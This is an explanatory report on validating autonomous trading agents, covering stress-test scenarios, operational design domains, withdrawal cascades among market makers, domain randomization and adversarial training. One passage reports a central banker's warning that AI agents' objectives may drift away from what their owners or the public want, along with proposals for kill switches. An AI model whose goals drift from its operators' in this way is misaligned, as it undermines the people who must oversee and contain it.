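The firms' answers were inconsistent with each other. Many funds expected to raise cash by borrowing against government bonds, but the banks did not intend to lend them as much as they wanted. In the market for sterling corporate bonds, firms wanted to sell far faster than others were willing to buy, and the Bank warned of a "jump to illiquidity". This rush to sell is the large-seller scenario at the scale of a whole market. The mismatched answers suggest that firms are poor at predicting each other's behaviour in a crisis.

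Still, this was one scenario, and the Bank says it was not a test of the individual firms. The exercise also had to leave out much of the detail of very high-frequency markets. A more basic limitation is that it relied on firms describing what they would do. Traders and risk managers can do that reasonably well, but a developer has to run a learned agent to find out how it would act.

The Bank of England is running a second system-wide exercise, which covers private markets, such as lending by investment funds. Its scenario is a five-year global recession, according to the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). Turmoil caused by AI is an option for the next exercise, but the Bank has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

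Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests and described the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see". Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. According to the letter, the Bank is analysing scenarios for how investment in AI and its adoption might affect the economy and the main financial markets. It is also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of herding, in which AI agents make similar trades at the same time and so deepen a crisis.

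The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched one such simulation, Project Logos, in June with the Bank of England and others. Its researchers will place portfolio managers built on large language models in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). They want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project was still running in late November.

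Project Logos studies AI agents in general, so a firm could not use its results to approve a particular market maker. Its agents also divide money among investments, which is a slower task than quoting prices. But BIS wants the simulated market to be reusable, and a later version could supply realistic opponents for scenarios about other traders' behaviour.

The *Dynamic Scenario Library*, which Breeden's letter links to, comes from an industry group that the Bank helps to lead. It contains two scenarios in which attackers use AI against financial firms. Both concern cyberattacks, but a trading agent can also fail without an attacker.

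Low demand may partly explain the lack of a library. In a survey that the Bank of England and another UK regulator published in October, 22% of responding firms had deployed agents with "conditional autonomy" and only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that trading firms were using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work, partly because such systems are hard to validate in markets where conditions and economic relationships can change quickly. The same difficulty would affect a scenario library.

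### Frequencies that drift

Driving developers weight each scenario by its frequency when they estimate risk. The estimate works only if those frequencies stay roughly the same between measurement and deployment. Traffic does change, but a cut-in is about as common now as it was last year. The frequencies of market scenarios can change much faster.

Suppose a developer wants to show that the large-seller scenario happens on fewer than one trading day in 1,000. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for fatal crashes works here as well, with days in place of miles:

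n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995 days

A developer needs about 3,000 trading days in a row without an event to be 95% confident that it happens less than once per 1,000 days. That is almost 12 years at 252 trading days a year. Measuring the frequency to within 20% would require about 96 events, which would take roughly 380 years at one event per 1,000 days.

Few markets stay the same for 12 years. When Spooner and Savani recorded their order books in 2010, the agents that retail brokers now offer did not exist. Suppose an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day for the first 11 years, and a change in the market then raised the chance to 1 in 250 for the final year. There would still be about a 28% chance that the event never happened in the 12 years. From that clean record, the developer would conclude that the event happens less than once in 1,000 days, when it now happens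 about once in 250.

Using only recent data does not solve the problem, because two years of trading without the event would show only that it happens less often than about once in 170 days, and that bound is much too weak.

The developer could also pool 100 shares to get 100 times as many observations each day. But the events would not all be independent, because trouble in markets tends to hit many shares at once, whereas crashes in different cities are mostly unrelated. Knight's router disrupted 154 stocks in the same 45 minutes, and counting those as 154 separate events would badly misjudge how often routers fail.

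The starting conditions of a scenario also change over time. The Bank of England based its first system-wide exercise on October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the market for loans against UK government bonds. During 2024 they became large borrowers, so the same shock would have affected them differently by the time the Bank published its results in November 2024.

A library can still be useful without reliable frequencies. For example, a developer can calculate how common a scenario would have to be before it mattered. Suppose the version of the agent that keeps buying earns 500 on a normal day and loses 19,500 in the scenario with bad news. It then breaks even if the scenario happens once every 39 normal days. A developer can judge whether the scenario is much rarer than that without 12 years of data. If it clearly is, its exact frequency makes little difference to the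 agent's average profit.

This reasoning fails for losses that could ruin the firm, because a collapsed firm cannot earn the money back on later days. Knight's $460 million loss was roughly that large, and the SEC found that it left the firm with serious capital problems. For such scenarios, a developer would do better to ignore how often they occur and require the agent to pass every time.

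## Can a trading agent have an operational design domain?

If an agent keeps failing a scenario, its developer can improve it or stop it from trading in those conditions. Developers of autonomous vehicles set similar limits when they write an operational design domain, which specifies the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in. Most of that work also applies to a trading agent. Leaving the domain is harder for a trading agent, because a market maker has no equivalent of pulling over to the side of the road.

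### How driving developers write a domain

The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. A second standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), gives developers a common structure for writing a domain down. It divides the conditions into three groups:

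- scenery, meaning whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights
- environmental conditions, such as rain, daylight and wireless connectivity
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself

ISO wants the boundaries to be objective, so a rain limit should be given in millimetres per hour rather than as "no heavy rain", which is open to argument. The developer can list what the domain includes and rule out everything else, or list what it excludes and allow everything else. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, call these restrictive and permissive definitions. A restrictive definition is the better choice for a market because it keeps the system out of dangers that nobody thought of.

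The conditions a vehicle was designed for may differ from those it will meet. ISO calls the conditions it will meet the target operational domain, and those around it at a given moment the current operational domain. For example, a taxi designed for dry roads may work in a city where it sometimes snows. According to ISO, no practical definition will cover everything that can happen there, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves its design domain. Developers should also run scenarios inside the design domain, outside it and at its boundary.

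In California the domain has legal force. A manufacturer must state it when applying for a permit to put driverless cars on public streets, according to a letter from the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). Regulators can also narrow it. In November 2026 the state ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo, which had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas, then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). A firm could narrow a trading agent's domain in the same way, for example by excluding the last half hour of the trading day.

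An operational design domain is useful only if the system detects when it is leaving the domain. ISO's standard does not set requirements for this monitoring, and Skoglund and colleagues found limited guidance on how to do it in real time. The developer of a trading agent would have to work out most of the monitoring method alone.

### Deriving the limits from data

Experts usually set the limits of an operational design domain early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often choose a sensible range for one condition but can hardly foresee how several conditions interact. For example, a market maker might cope with high volatility when the order book is full, and with a thin book when prices are calm, but not with high volatility and a thin book together. Separate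 limits on volatility and depth would either allow this dangerous combination or forbid at least one safe one.

Their method starts from recorded conditions that the developer counts as inside the domain. Each record gives any new set of conditions x a score, which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The method then combines the scores from all N records:

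total score = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × … × (1 − score_N)

The new conditions are inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose today's market scores 0.5 against one recorded day, 0.4 against another, and 0 against the rest. The total is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4), or 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, today's market is inside the domain, although neither day would have been enough alone.

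The developer can also supply records that are definitely outside the domain. If one of these scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the record that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until all of them are safely below the threshold. The researchers set the threshold using records they held back, based on how often they are willing to exclude good conditions by mistake.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation problem. Applying it to a market would add two difficulties. First, somebody has to decide which days count as inside the domain, and a day can be profitable without being safe. Second, the method relies only on what it measures, so it will still classify the market as familiar if volatility and depth look the same as last year but the other traders have changed their strategies.

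### A domain for the example market maker

The table gives a simple domain for the example agent. The limits are made up, except the position limit, which comes from Spooner and Savani's agent.

| Condition | Limit | Can the agent measure it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading phase | Continuous trading only, with no auctions or halts | Yes, because the exchange publishes its timetable and announces halts |
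| Spread | At most three times its usual size | Yes, from the order book |
| Position | At most 10,000 shares in either direction | Yes, if the exchange confirms trades promptly |
| Depth | At least 20,000 shares waiting on each side, within 0.5% of the mid-price | Partly, because other traders can cancel those orders |
| Data delay | At most 50 milliseconds | Partly, because silence can mean a quiet market or a broken connection |
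| Volatility | At most twice its usual level | Late, because the agent has to estimate it from past price changes |

Volatility is the most awkward condition to monitor because the agent's estimate lags behind the true value. Suppose the agent estimates volatility from the price change in each of the last 30 minutes. If the true volatility suddenly triples, the estimate takes about 11 minutes to double. In the large-seller scenario, more than half of the 20-minute sale would be over by then.

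An estimate from the last five minutes would get there in about two minutes, but it would rest on only five price changes. Even if volatility never changed and price moves followed a bell curve, an agent that checked every five minutes would get a false alarm about once every eight trading days. Extreme moves are more common in real markets than under a bell curve, so false alarms would be more frequent. The developer might therefore rely more on spread and depth, which the agent can at least read from the current order book.

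Other conditions would be useful limits if the agent could observe them. In the large-seller scenario, the agent that kept buying did well when there was no bad news and badly when there was. Excluding "sales caused by bad news" from the domain would solve this, but the agent may see the same falling price in both cases during the sale. "Normal market conditions" has the same problem, since people often agree on what was normal only later. The developer has to test such conditions as scenarios, because the agent can't use them to decide when to stop.

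### What counts as stopping?

When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition. In J3016 this is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, the car might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights.

Stopping is not always safe. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the definition, because a car that stops in a busy traffic lane may not make anyone much safer (Smith, *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). The problem also arises in negotiations on a UN regulation for automated driving. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), the text would not require manufacturers to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place, and it does not define an unsafe place.

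For a market maker, the closest equivalent of a parked car is having no orders in the book and no shares. Cancelling the orders takes a fraction of a second, but selling the shares is harder. If the agent just stops quoting, it keeps its shares and can keep losing money while the price falls. Other traders also have one fewer buyer and seller to trade with. If the agent sells everything at once, it pushes the price down further.

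It could also sell slowly. In the earlier scenario, 10,000 shares normally change hands each minute. If the agent limits itself to a tenth of that, it needs ten minutes to sell 10,000 shares, trading all the while in conditions it was not designed for. The developer could limit the agent's position based on how quickly it must be able to sell, as a driver chooses a speed that allows for the stopping distance. An agent that must sell everything within two minutes could hold at most 2,000 shares. This limit assumes that trading continues at its normal pace, but the agent is most likely to need to exit when it doesn't.

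The best exit also depends on which limit the agent has crossed. If its data is late, it should cancel its orders at once, but a market order based on old prices could be expensive. If it has reached its position limit, it can keep quoting on the side that reduces the position, as Spooner and Savani's agent does. If the exchange has halted trading, it can't sell. A trading agent therefore needs a separate fallback for each limit, and the developer has to test each one.

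### Ten market makers and one volatility limit

So far, only one agent has left the market. The following hypothetical example shows what can happen when several agents have similar domains.

Ten equal market makers quote the same share. The first stops quoting when volatility exceeds 2.0 times its usual level, the second at 2.2, the third at 2.4, and so on up to 3.8 for the tenth. Suppose also that volatility rises as market makers leave:

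volatility = starting volatility × 10 / number of market makers remaining

With a starting volatility of 1.95, nobody leaves. With 2.05, this happens:

| Market makers remaining | Volatility | Lowest remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.28 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 2.93 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.42 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 3.0 |

At 4.10, volatility exceeds the highest limit, so the last five agents leave. A 5% difference in starting volatility determines whether the share has ten market makers or none. Each agent stayed within the limits of its own domain, and a replay test of any one agent would have found nothing wrong, because the other nine would not have reacted.

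The cascade continues because each departure raises volatility by at least 11%, while the next limit is at most 10% higher than the last. But the formula is only an assumption. If volatility rose with the square root of 10 / number remaining, the first departure would raise it from 2.05 to 2.16, which is below the second market maker's limit, so nobody else would leave. To know whether a real market is at risk, a developer would have to measure how much volatility rises when market makers withdraw. This is difficult to learn from recordings, because high volatility also causes market makers to withdraw.

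### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo's cars on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer.

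The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above normal and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. These times come from the company's answers to the state regulator's questions (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and were classed as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to collect the remaining cars. Waymo says that some of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

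According to San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March that a member of the city's emergency staff had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. At the hearing, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants.

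A shared queue can fail suddenly. In an invented example, the assistants can answer 60 requests a minute, but 70 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. Meanwhile, the waiting cars obstruct traffic. Smith noticed that some waiting cars were blocking each other, and suggests that this is hard to untangle if the system treats every car as independent.

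Waymo had designed for a single car meeting a dark traffic signal, but had planned less well for hundreds of cars requesting help on the same evening. A market maker's operational design domain has the same gap if it describes the share's volatility but ignores how many other agents will leave the market at the same volatility level.

Waymo controlled every car in its fleet, so it told them all to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out. Ten rival market makers have no common operator. The exchange comes closest, since it can see who has stopped quoting. It could publish a warning when several have left within a minute, but the warning might persuade the others to leave sooner.

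### Can anything stop the cascade?

Breeden warned about similar agents in a speech in June 2026, but saw a greater danger if the agents' objectives drift away from what their owners or the public want. Regulators have mostly asked whether each firm can use its models well. Breeden argued that they must now also ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what the models do together. In November, according to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions might affect markets by responding to similar information.

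Giving agents different limits is not enough, because the ten market makers already had them. The gaps between their limits would have to be much wider for them to leave one at a time as conditions got worse. The second limit would have to be above 2.22, the sixth above 4 and the tenth above 20. So the last market maker would have to keep quoting at more than ten times the volatility that drove out the first. Few firms would volunteer for that. An exchange could pay one to do it, but the payment would have to cover very large losses.

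Gradual withdrawal works better. Suppose each market maker halves the size of its orders when volatility exceeds its limit, and volatility rises as the total size of all orders falls. If volatility starts at 2.05, the first market maker cuts back and volatility rises to 2.16, which is still within the others' limits. But if it starts above 2.25, all ten end up at half size and volatility doubles. They are still quoting, which is much better than an empty order book, but all ten are trading outside their original domains. The developer would have to define a second, wider domain for smaller orders and test the agent there as well.

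The exchange can also halt trading. US stock exchanges did this on four days in March 2020, pausing all share trading for 15 minutes each time after the S&P 500 index had fallen by 7%. If the exchange in the example halted trading as soon as volatility passed 3.0, six market makers would still be quoting when the halt began. A halt stops the sellers as well as the market makers, and gives people time to find out what has happened. But because nobody can sell during a halt, traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts.

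Reopening also needs care, because all ten market makers have to return together. Suppose the underlying volatility has fallen back to 1.95, a level at which all ten could stay. If only the last six come back, volatility will be 3.25, which is above the limits of three of them, and the cascade will start again. An opening auction could help, because it collects everyone's orders before any trading takes place.

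Breeden also suggested that researchers explore whether "circuit breakers or kill switches" could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

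The effect of such a switch would depend on whom it stopped. If it disconnected only AI agents, and all ten market makers were AI agents, it would complete the cascade in a single step while everyone else was still trying to trade. Somebody would also have to manage the positions those agents left open. A kill switch makes more sense for an agent that is sending orders it shouldn't, as Knight's router did in 2012. Cutting off that router in the first minute would have prevented most of the damage, though Knight would still have had some unwanted shares to sell. However, someone has to recognise the fault first, and Knight's staff misjudged it.

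## How does domain randomization carry a policy from simulation to the world?

An operational design domain keeps an agent out of conditions it can't handle, while domain randomization is meant to produce an agent that can handle more conditions, including the real ones, which no simulator matches exactly. Domain randomization and most of the evidence for it come from robotics.

### What the training maximizes

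A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer looks for the policy that earns the most reward in one simulator. In domain randomization, the simulator has adjustable parameters, such as the friction of a table, and the developer chooses a probability distribution for them. The best policy is then the one with the highest average reward over all the draws:

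J(π) = average over draws μ from ρ of (expected total reward of policy π in a simulation with parameters μ)

Here ρ is the chosen distribution and μ is one draw from it. The policy does not receive μ, because the true values would not be available in the real world.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to a target, and the table is equally likely to be slippery or rough. These success rates are invented:

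| Push | Slippery table | Rough table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hard | 10% | 90% | 50% |

If the arm gets only one push, the medium push has the highest average success rate, although it isn't the best choice on either table. If the developer makes 95% of the simulated tables slippery, the gentle push has the highest average, at 86%, and the arm will then usually fail on a rough table. But if the arm can nudge the puck first and record how far it slid, it can pick the right push and succeed 90% of the time on both tables.

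### One round of training

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a real robot arm to do this task. Each round of their training went as follows:

1. The program drew a target for the puck and a set of simulation parameters.
2. The policy controlled the simulated arm for 100 steps, or about four seconds, without access to the parameters.
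3. The program stored the run together with its parameters.
4. It then picked stored runs to learn from. In most of them it replaced the target with a position that the puck had actually reached, so that even a failed run showed how to get the puck somewhere.
5. A second network, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow each action. The program corrected the critic's estimates and then adjusted the policy towards actions that the critic rated highly.

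The critic did receive the parameters, which made its estimates more accurate. This was harmless because after training the robot needs only the policy.

Training randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5. Most parameters stayed fixed during a run, but the delay between actions and the sensor noise varied from step to step. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

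### From random textures to a Rubik's Cube

Early work randomized what a robot sees. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They deliberately made the simulated training images varied rather than realistic, with random colours and patterns on every surface and random lights and camera positions. On real webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table.

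Peng and colleagues then randomized the physics, with these results:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last eight steps as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Randomization clearly helped. The advantage of learned memory is less certain, because 12 and 20 trials are too few to rule out luck. The policy with learned memory still succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

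Choosing the ranges manually is slow, so Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They started with a single simulation whose parameters they had measured on the real hand. Their program regularly set one parameter to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It widened the range a little if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly.

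One test compared hand-picked randomization ranges with automatic ones on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times. With hand-picked ranges, the policy averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. A much longer training run with even wider ranges raised the real-hand average to 32. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large.

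An older policy with hand-picked ranges had averaged 18.8 on the real hand. When the researchers tested it again, it scored only 4, presumably because they had since modified the hand. A policy that transfers successfully can therefore perform much worse after the real system changes, which is worrying for policies used in markets.

Developers can also fit the distribution of simulation parameters to real data. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) describes a method for this called SimOpt. The developer trains a policy in simulation and runs it on the real robot. SimOpt then runs the same policy in simulations with various parameters and shifts the distribution towards the parameters that best reproduce the real run. It limits the size of each shift because the policy may behave unpredictably in simulations very different from those it trained on. The developer then trains again on the new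 distribution.

### The record in driving and robotics

Driving researchers have mostly tested domain randomization on small vehicles. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*, Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020) trained a miniature robot car in simulation, and the car then succeeded in 48 of 50 runs on a physical model road. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a small vehicle avoided an obstacle in a laboratory corridor in every real-world trial, although its path varied more from side to side than in simulation.

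Simulation scores can be a poor guide to which kinds of randomization matter. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), a policy trained without random disturbances completed 80% of its simulated runs and one trained with every kind of randomization completed 75%, but only the second worked on the real vehicle.

The best recent results for driving in ordinary traffic come from simulation. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy while randomizing traffic, vehicle sizes and limits on steering and acceleration. It scored 94.19 out of 100 on a standard simulated driving test, slightly above the 93.8 of an earlier system, Gigaflow. Unlike the policy in the objective above, theirs receives many of the random values as input, so a developer has to supply suitable values when using it. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation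 Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the sim-to-real gap as a central obstacle to learned navigation.

The record is stronger for other robots. The November survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot walked outdoors after training only in randomized simulations, and that a drone beat human racing champions, helped by corrections from real flights. Cloth is harder to handle, and in one study a robot succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task but only 40% on diagonal folding.

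He and Xu also graded the evidence for 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality. In 34 cases, the researchers had isolated the method's effect with a controlled comparison. Only three also reported how much the results varied between trials or training runs, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any claim. Their survey excludes autonomous driving.

### A theory of why it works

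Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of M possible environments. One of them is the real world, but nobody knows which. Each training run takes place in an environment drawn at random, and the training finds the policy with the highest average reward. They define the gap as follows:

gap = reward of the best policy for the real world − reward of the trained policy in the real world

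If each step earns at most 1, the gap over H steps can't exceed H. Under certain conditions, they prove that it grows no faster than

D × √(M³ × H × log(M × H))

where D limits how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from any situation to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of H. For a run that is 100 times longer, it is about ten times as large, so the permitted loss per step falls to about a tenth.

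One part of the proof starts with a hypothetical policy that works out which environment it is in and then acts well, falling at most C short of the best possible reward in each. Its total shortfall over all M environments is at most M × C. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its total shortfall can't be larger. Even if all of that shortfall occurred in the real world, the gap would be at most M × C.

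The rest of the proof constructs such a policy. It needs memory because, to recognise its environment, it has to compare what it did with what happened next, as the arm does when it nudges the puck. Without memory, the loss per step may never shrink in the worst case.

The proof also assumes that the real world is one of the M environments and that the agent can recover from any mistake. If the agent can't recover, as when a trading firm has lost its capital, the gap may grow as fast as H, and the training then guarantees nothing.

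When a parameter such as friction can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many possible environments. The theory then requires that similar environments give similar rewards, and that randomly drawn environments are close to the real world often enough. The guarantee weakens as close draws become rarer. If a developer doubles the ranges of ten independent parameters, the chance of drawing all ten near their true values falls by a factor of 1,024, and the main part of the bound grows by about the same factor.

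The bound is loose even in the simple case. With ten environments and D equal to 10, the bound drops below H only for runs longer than about 100,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The runs of Peng and colleagues lasted 100 or 200 steps, so the theorem can't explain their success, though it gives a good reason to expect memory to help.

### When the ranges or the simulator are wrong

If the ranges are too narrow, the real world lies outside them and the policy may fail there. If they are too wide, the policy may become too cautious, like the arm that uses a medium push on every table. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, measured this drawback on a four-legged robot called Minitaur. Across simulated tests, controllers trained with randomization performed more consistently but received lower rewards on average.

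They therefore took a robot apart, weighed its pieces and let the mass vary by only 20%. They let its inertia vary by 50% because they could only estimate it. Later researchers also measured what they could. *Walk These Ways* (2022) uses a fixed delay of about 20 milliseconds, measured on the robot, because unnecessary randomization makes a policy too cautious. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), racing drones trained with thrust and drag within 10% of an accurate model and mass within 5%, then flew without further training.

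The robot hand did best with the widest randomization ranges, which seems to contradict this. But its training program widened a range only while the policy was still performing well, and the policy had memory and months of training. When Akkaya and colleagues used wide ranges from the start, the policy learned much more slowly.

No randomization range helps if the simulator lacks an important mechanism. In the original Minitaur simulation, motors responded instantly and sensor readings arrived without delay. The real robot had a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds, and each increase in motor current added less force than the last. A controller trained in the original simulation made the real robot fall over immediately.

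The controllers failed on the real robot when the simulator lacked a realistic motor model or the delay, and random pushes during training did not fix this. Tan and colleagues did not test random parameters on the uncorrected simulator, but elsewhere they found that random parameters and random pushes had similar effects. With both corrections, the robot galloped at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 in reality. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer four-legged robot, which needed a learned model of its motors as well as randomization.

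He and Xu suggest a way to tell these problems apart. If the robot is too cautious, the developer should check whether the ranges are too wide. If it fails abruptly, the developer should compare real and simulated movements to look for something missing from the simulator.

### Mass and friction in a market

The following pairs are analogies that a developer could use as a starting point:

| Robot | Market |
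|---|---|
| Mass: how little an object moves when pushed | Depth: how little the price moves when the agent trades |
| Friction: what each movement costs | Spread and fees: what each market order costs |
| Damping: how quickly motion dies away | How quickly the order book refills after a large trade |
| Delay between command and movement | Delay between sending an order and its arrival at the exchange |
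| Sensor noise | Late or incomplete data about the order book |
| Random pushes | Price jumps caused by other traders |

For a market maker, the developer would also vary how often other traders fill its quotes, which has no obvious equivalent in robotics.

Like the first Minitaur simulation, a replay test lacks a mechanism. Its prices do not respond to the agent's trades, so the developer has no price response to randomize, and varying the fees or the delay would not add one.

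Market quantities also depend on each other more than a puck's mass and friction do. Suppose volatility is high on a tenth of trading days, and the order book is thin on exactly those days. A developer who draws the two independently would produce the dangerous combination on only 1% of simulated days, and would produce one condition without the other, which never happens in the market, on another 18%. Drawing them together would be better, for example by picking a recorded day at random and varying both quantities around that day's values.

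## Does training across randomized markets make a market maker more robust?

Several groups have trained market makers in randomized markets, most of them using the same simple market model. In the study the others build on, randomizing the markets helped only a little. Training against an adversary that chose the market conditions helped much more, but so did a simple penalty for holding inventory.

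### The Avellaneda-Stoikov model

Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published the model in 2008. It has a price that moves at random and a formula for how often the market maker's quotes fill, but no queues or cancellations. The studies here that use it set the length of each simulated run to 1 and divide it into 200 steps of 0.005 each.

The price starts at 100 and changes in every step as follows:

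change in price = b × length of step + random noise

The drift b is the average speed at which the price rises or falls. If b is 5, the price rises on average by 5 over a run. Noise typically shifts the final price by about 2 in either direction.

In each step, the market maker posts one quote to buy a unit and one to sell a unit. Orders that fill a quote arrive at random, and they arrive less often when the quote is further from the current price:

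arrival rate = A × exp(−k × distance)

A is the number of orders per run that would fill a quote placed exactly at the current price, and k determines how quickly that number falls with distance. Avellaneda and Stoikov used A = 140 and k = 1.5. If the price doesn't move, those values give these results:

| Distance of each quote from the price | Fills per run on each side | Total profit per run |
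|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 89 | 54 |
| 0.67 | 51 | 69 |
| 1.20 | 23 | 56 |

Close quotes fill often but earn little each time, while distant quotes rarely fill. The best distance is 1/k, or about 0.67.

Each fill also changes the market maker's inventory and cash. Suppose it buys one unit at 99.33 when the price is 100. Its cash falls by 99.33 and its inventory rises to 1, so its wealth (cash + inventory × price) rises by 0.67. If the price drops to 98.50 before it can sell, its wealth is 0.83 below where it started.

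Avellaneda and Stoikov calculated the best quotes for a market maker that knows b, A and k. A real market maker has to estimate these values, which change over time.

### Fixed, random and adversarial training

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of training a market maker that doesn't know the values:

| Training | b | A | k | Who chooses the values |
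|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 140 | 1.5 | Nobody, because they never change |
| Random | −5 to 5 | 105 to 175 | 1.125 to 1.875 | Chance, once per run |
| Adversarial | −5 to 5 | 105 to 175 | 1.125 to 1.875 | An adversary, in every step |

Adversarial training adds an adversary, a second learning program that gains whatever the market maker loses. Random training maximizes average profit, as in robotics, while adversarial training looks for the policy that does best in the least favourable market the ranges allow.

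The market maker sees only the time and its own inventory. The adversary sees both too, although real competitors usually can't see a market maker's inventory. Spooner and Savani trained each market maker for a million runs while the adversary also learned, then tested the market maker 100,000 times in the fixed market.

| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final inventory |
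|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Random | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
| Adversarial | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
| Fixed, with an inventory penalty | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |

The Sharpe ratio here is the average profit divided by its standard deviation. Random training barely changed this ratio. Adversarial training reduced the standard deviation by almost half while lowering profit by only about 3%.

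The market maker in the last row trained without an adversary. Training subtracted 0.01 × inventory² from its reward at every step, and this penalty alone brought it close to the adversarially trained market maker. The kind of penalty mattered, though, and those applied only at the end of a run gave Sharpe ratios between 6.00 and 7.25.

Neither method could have done much better. About 100 quotes fill in a run, give or take 10, and each earns roughly 0.7, so random variation in the number of orders makes profit vary by about 7, even for a market maker that carries almost no inventory.

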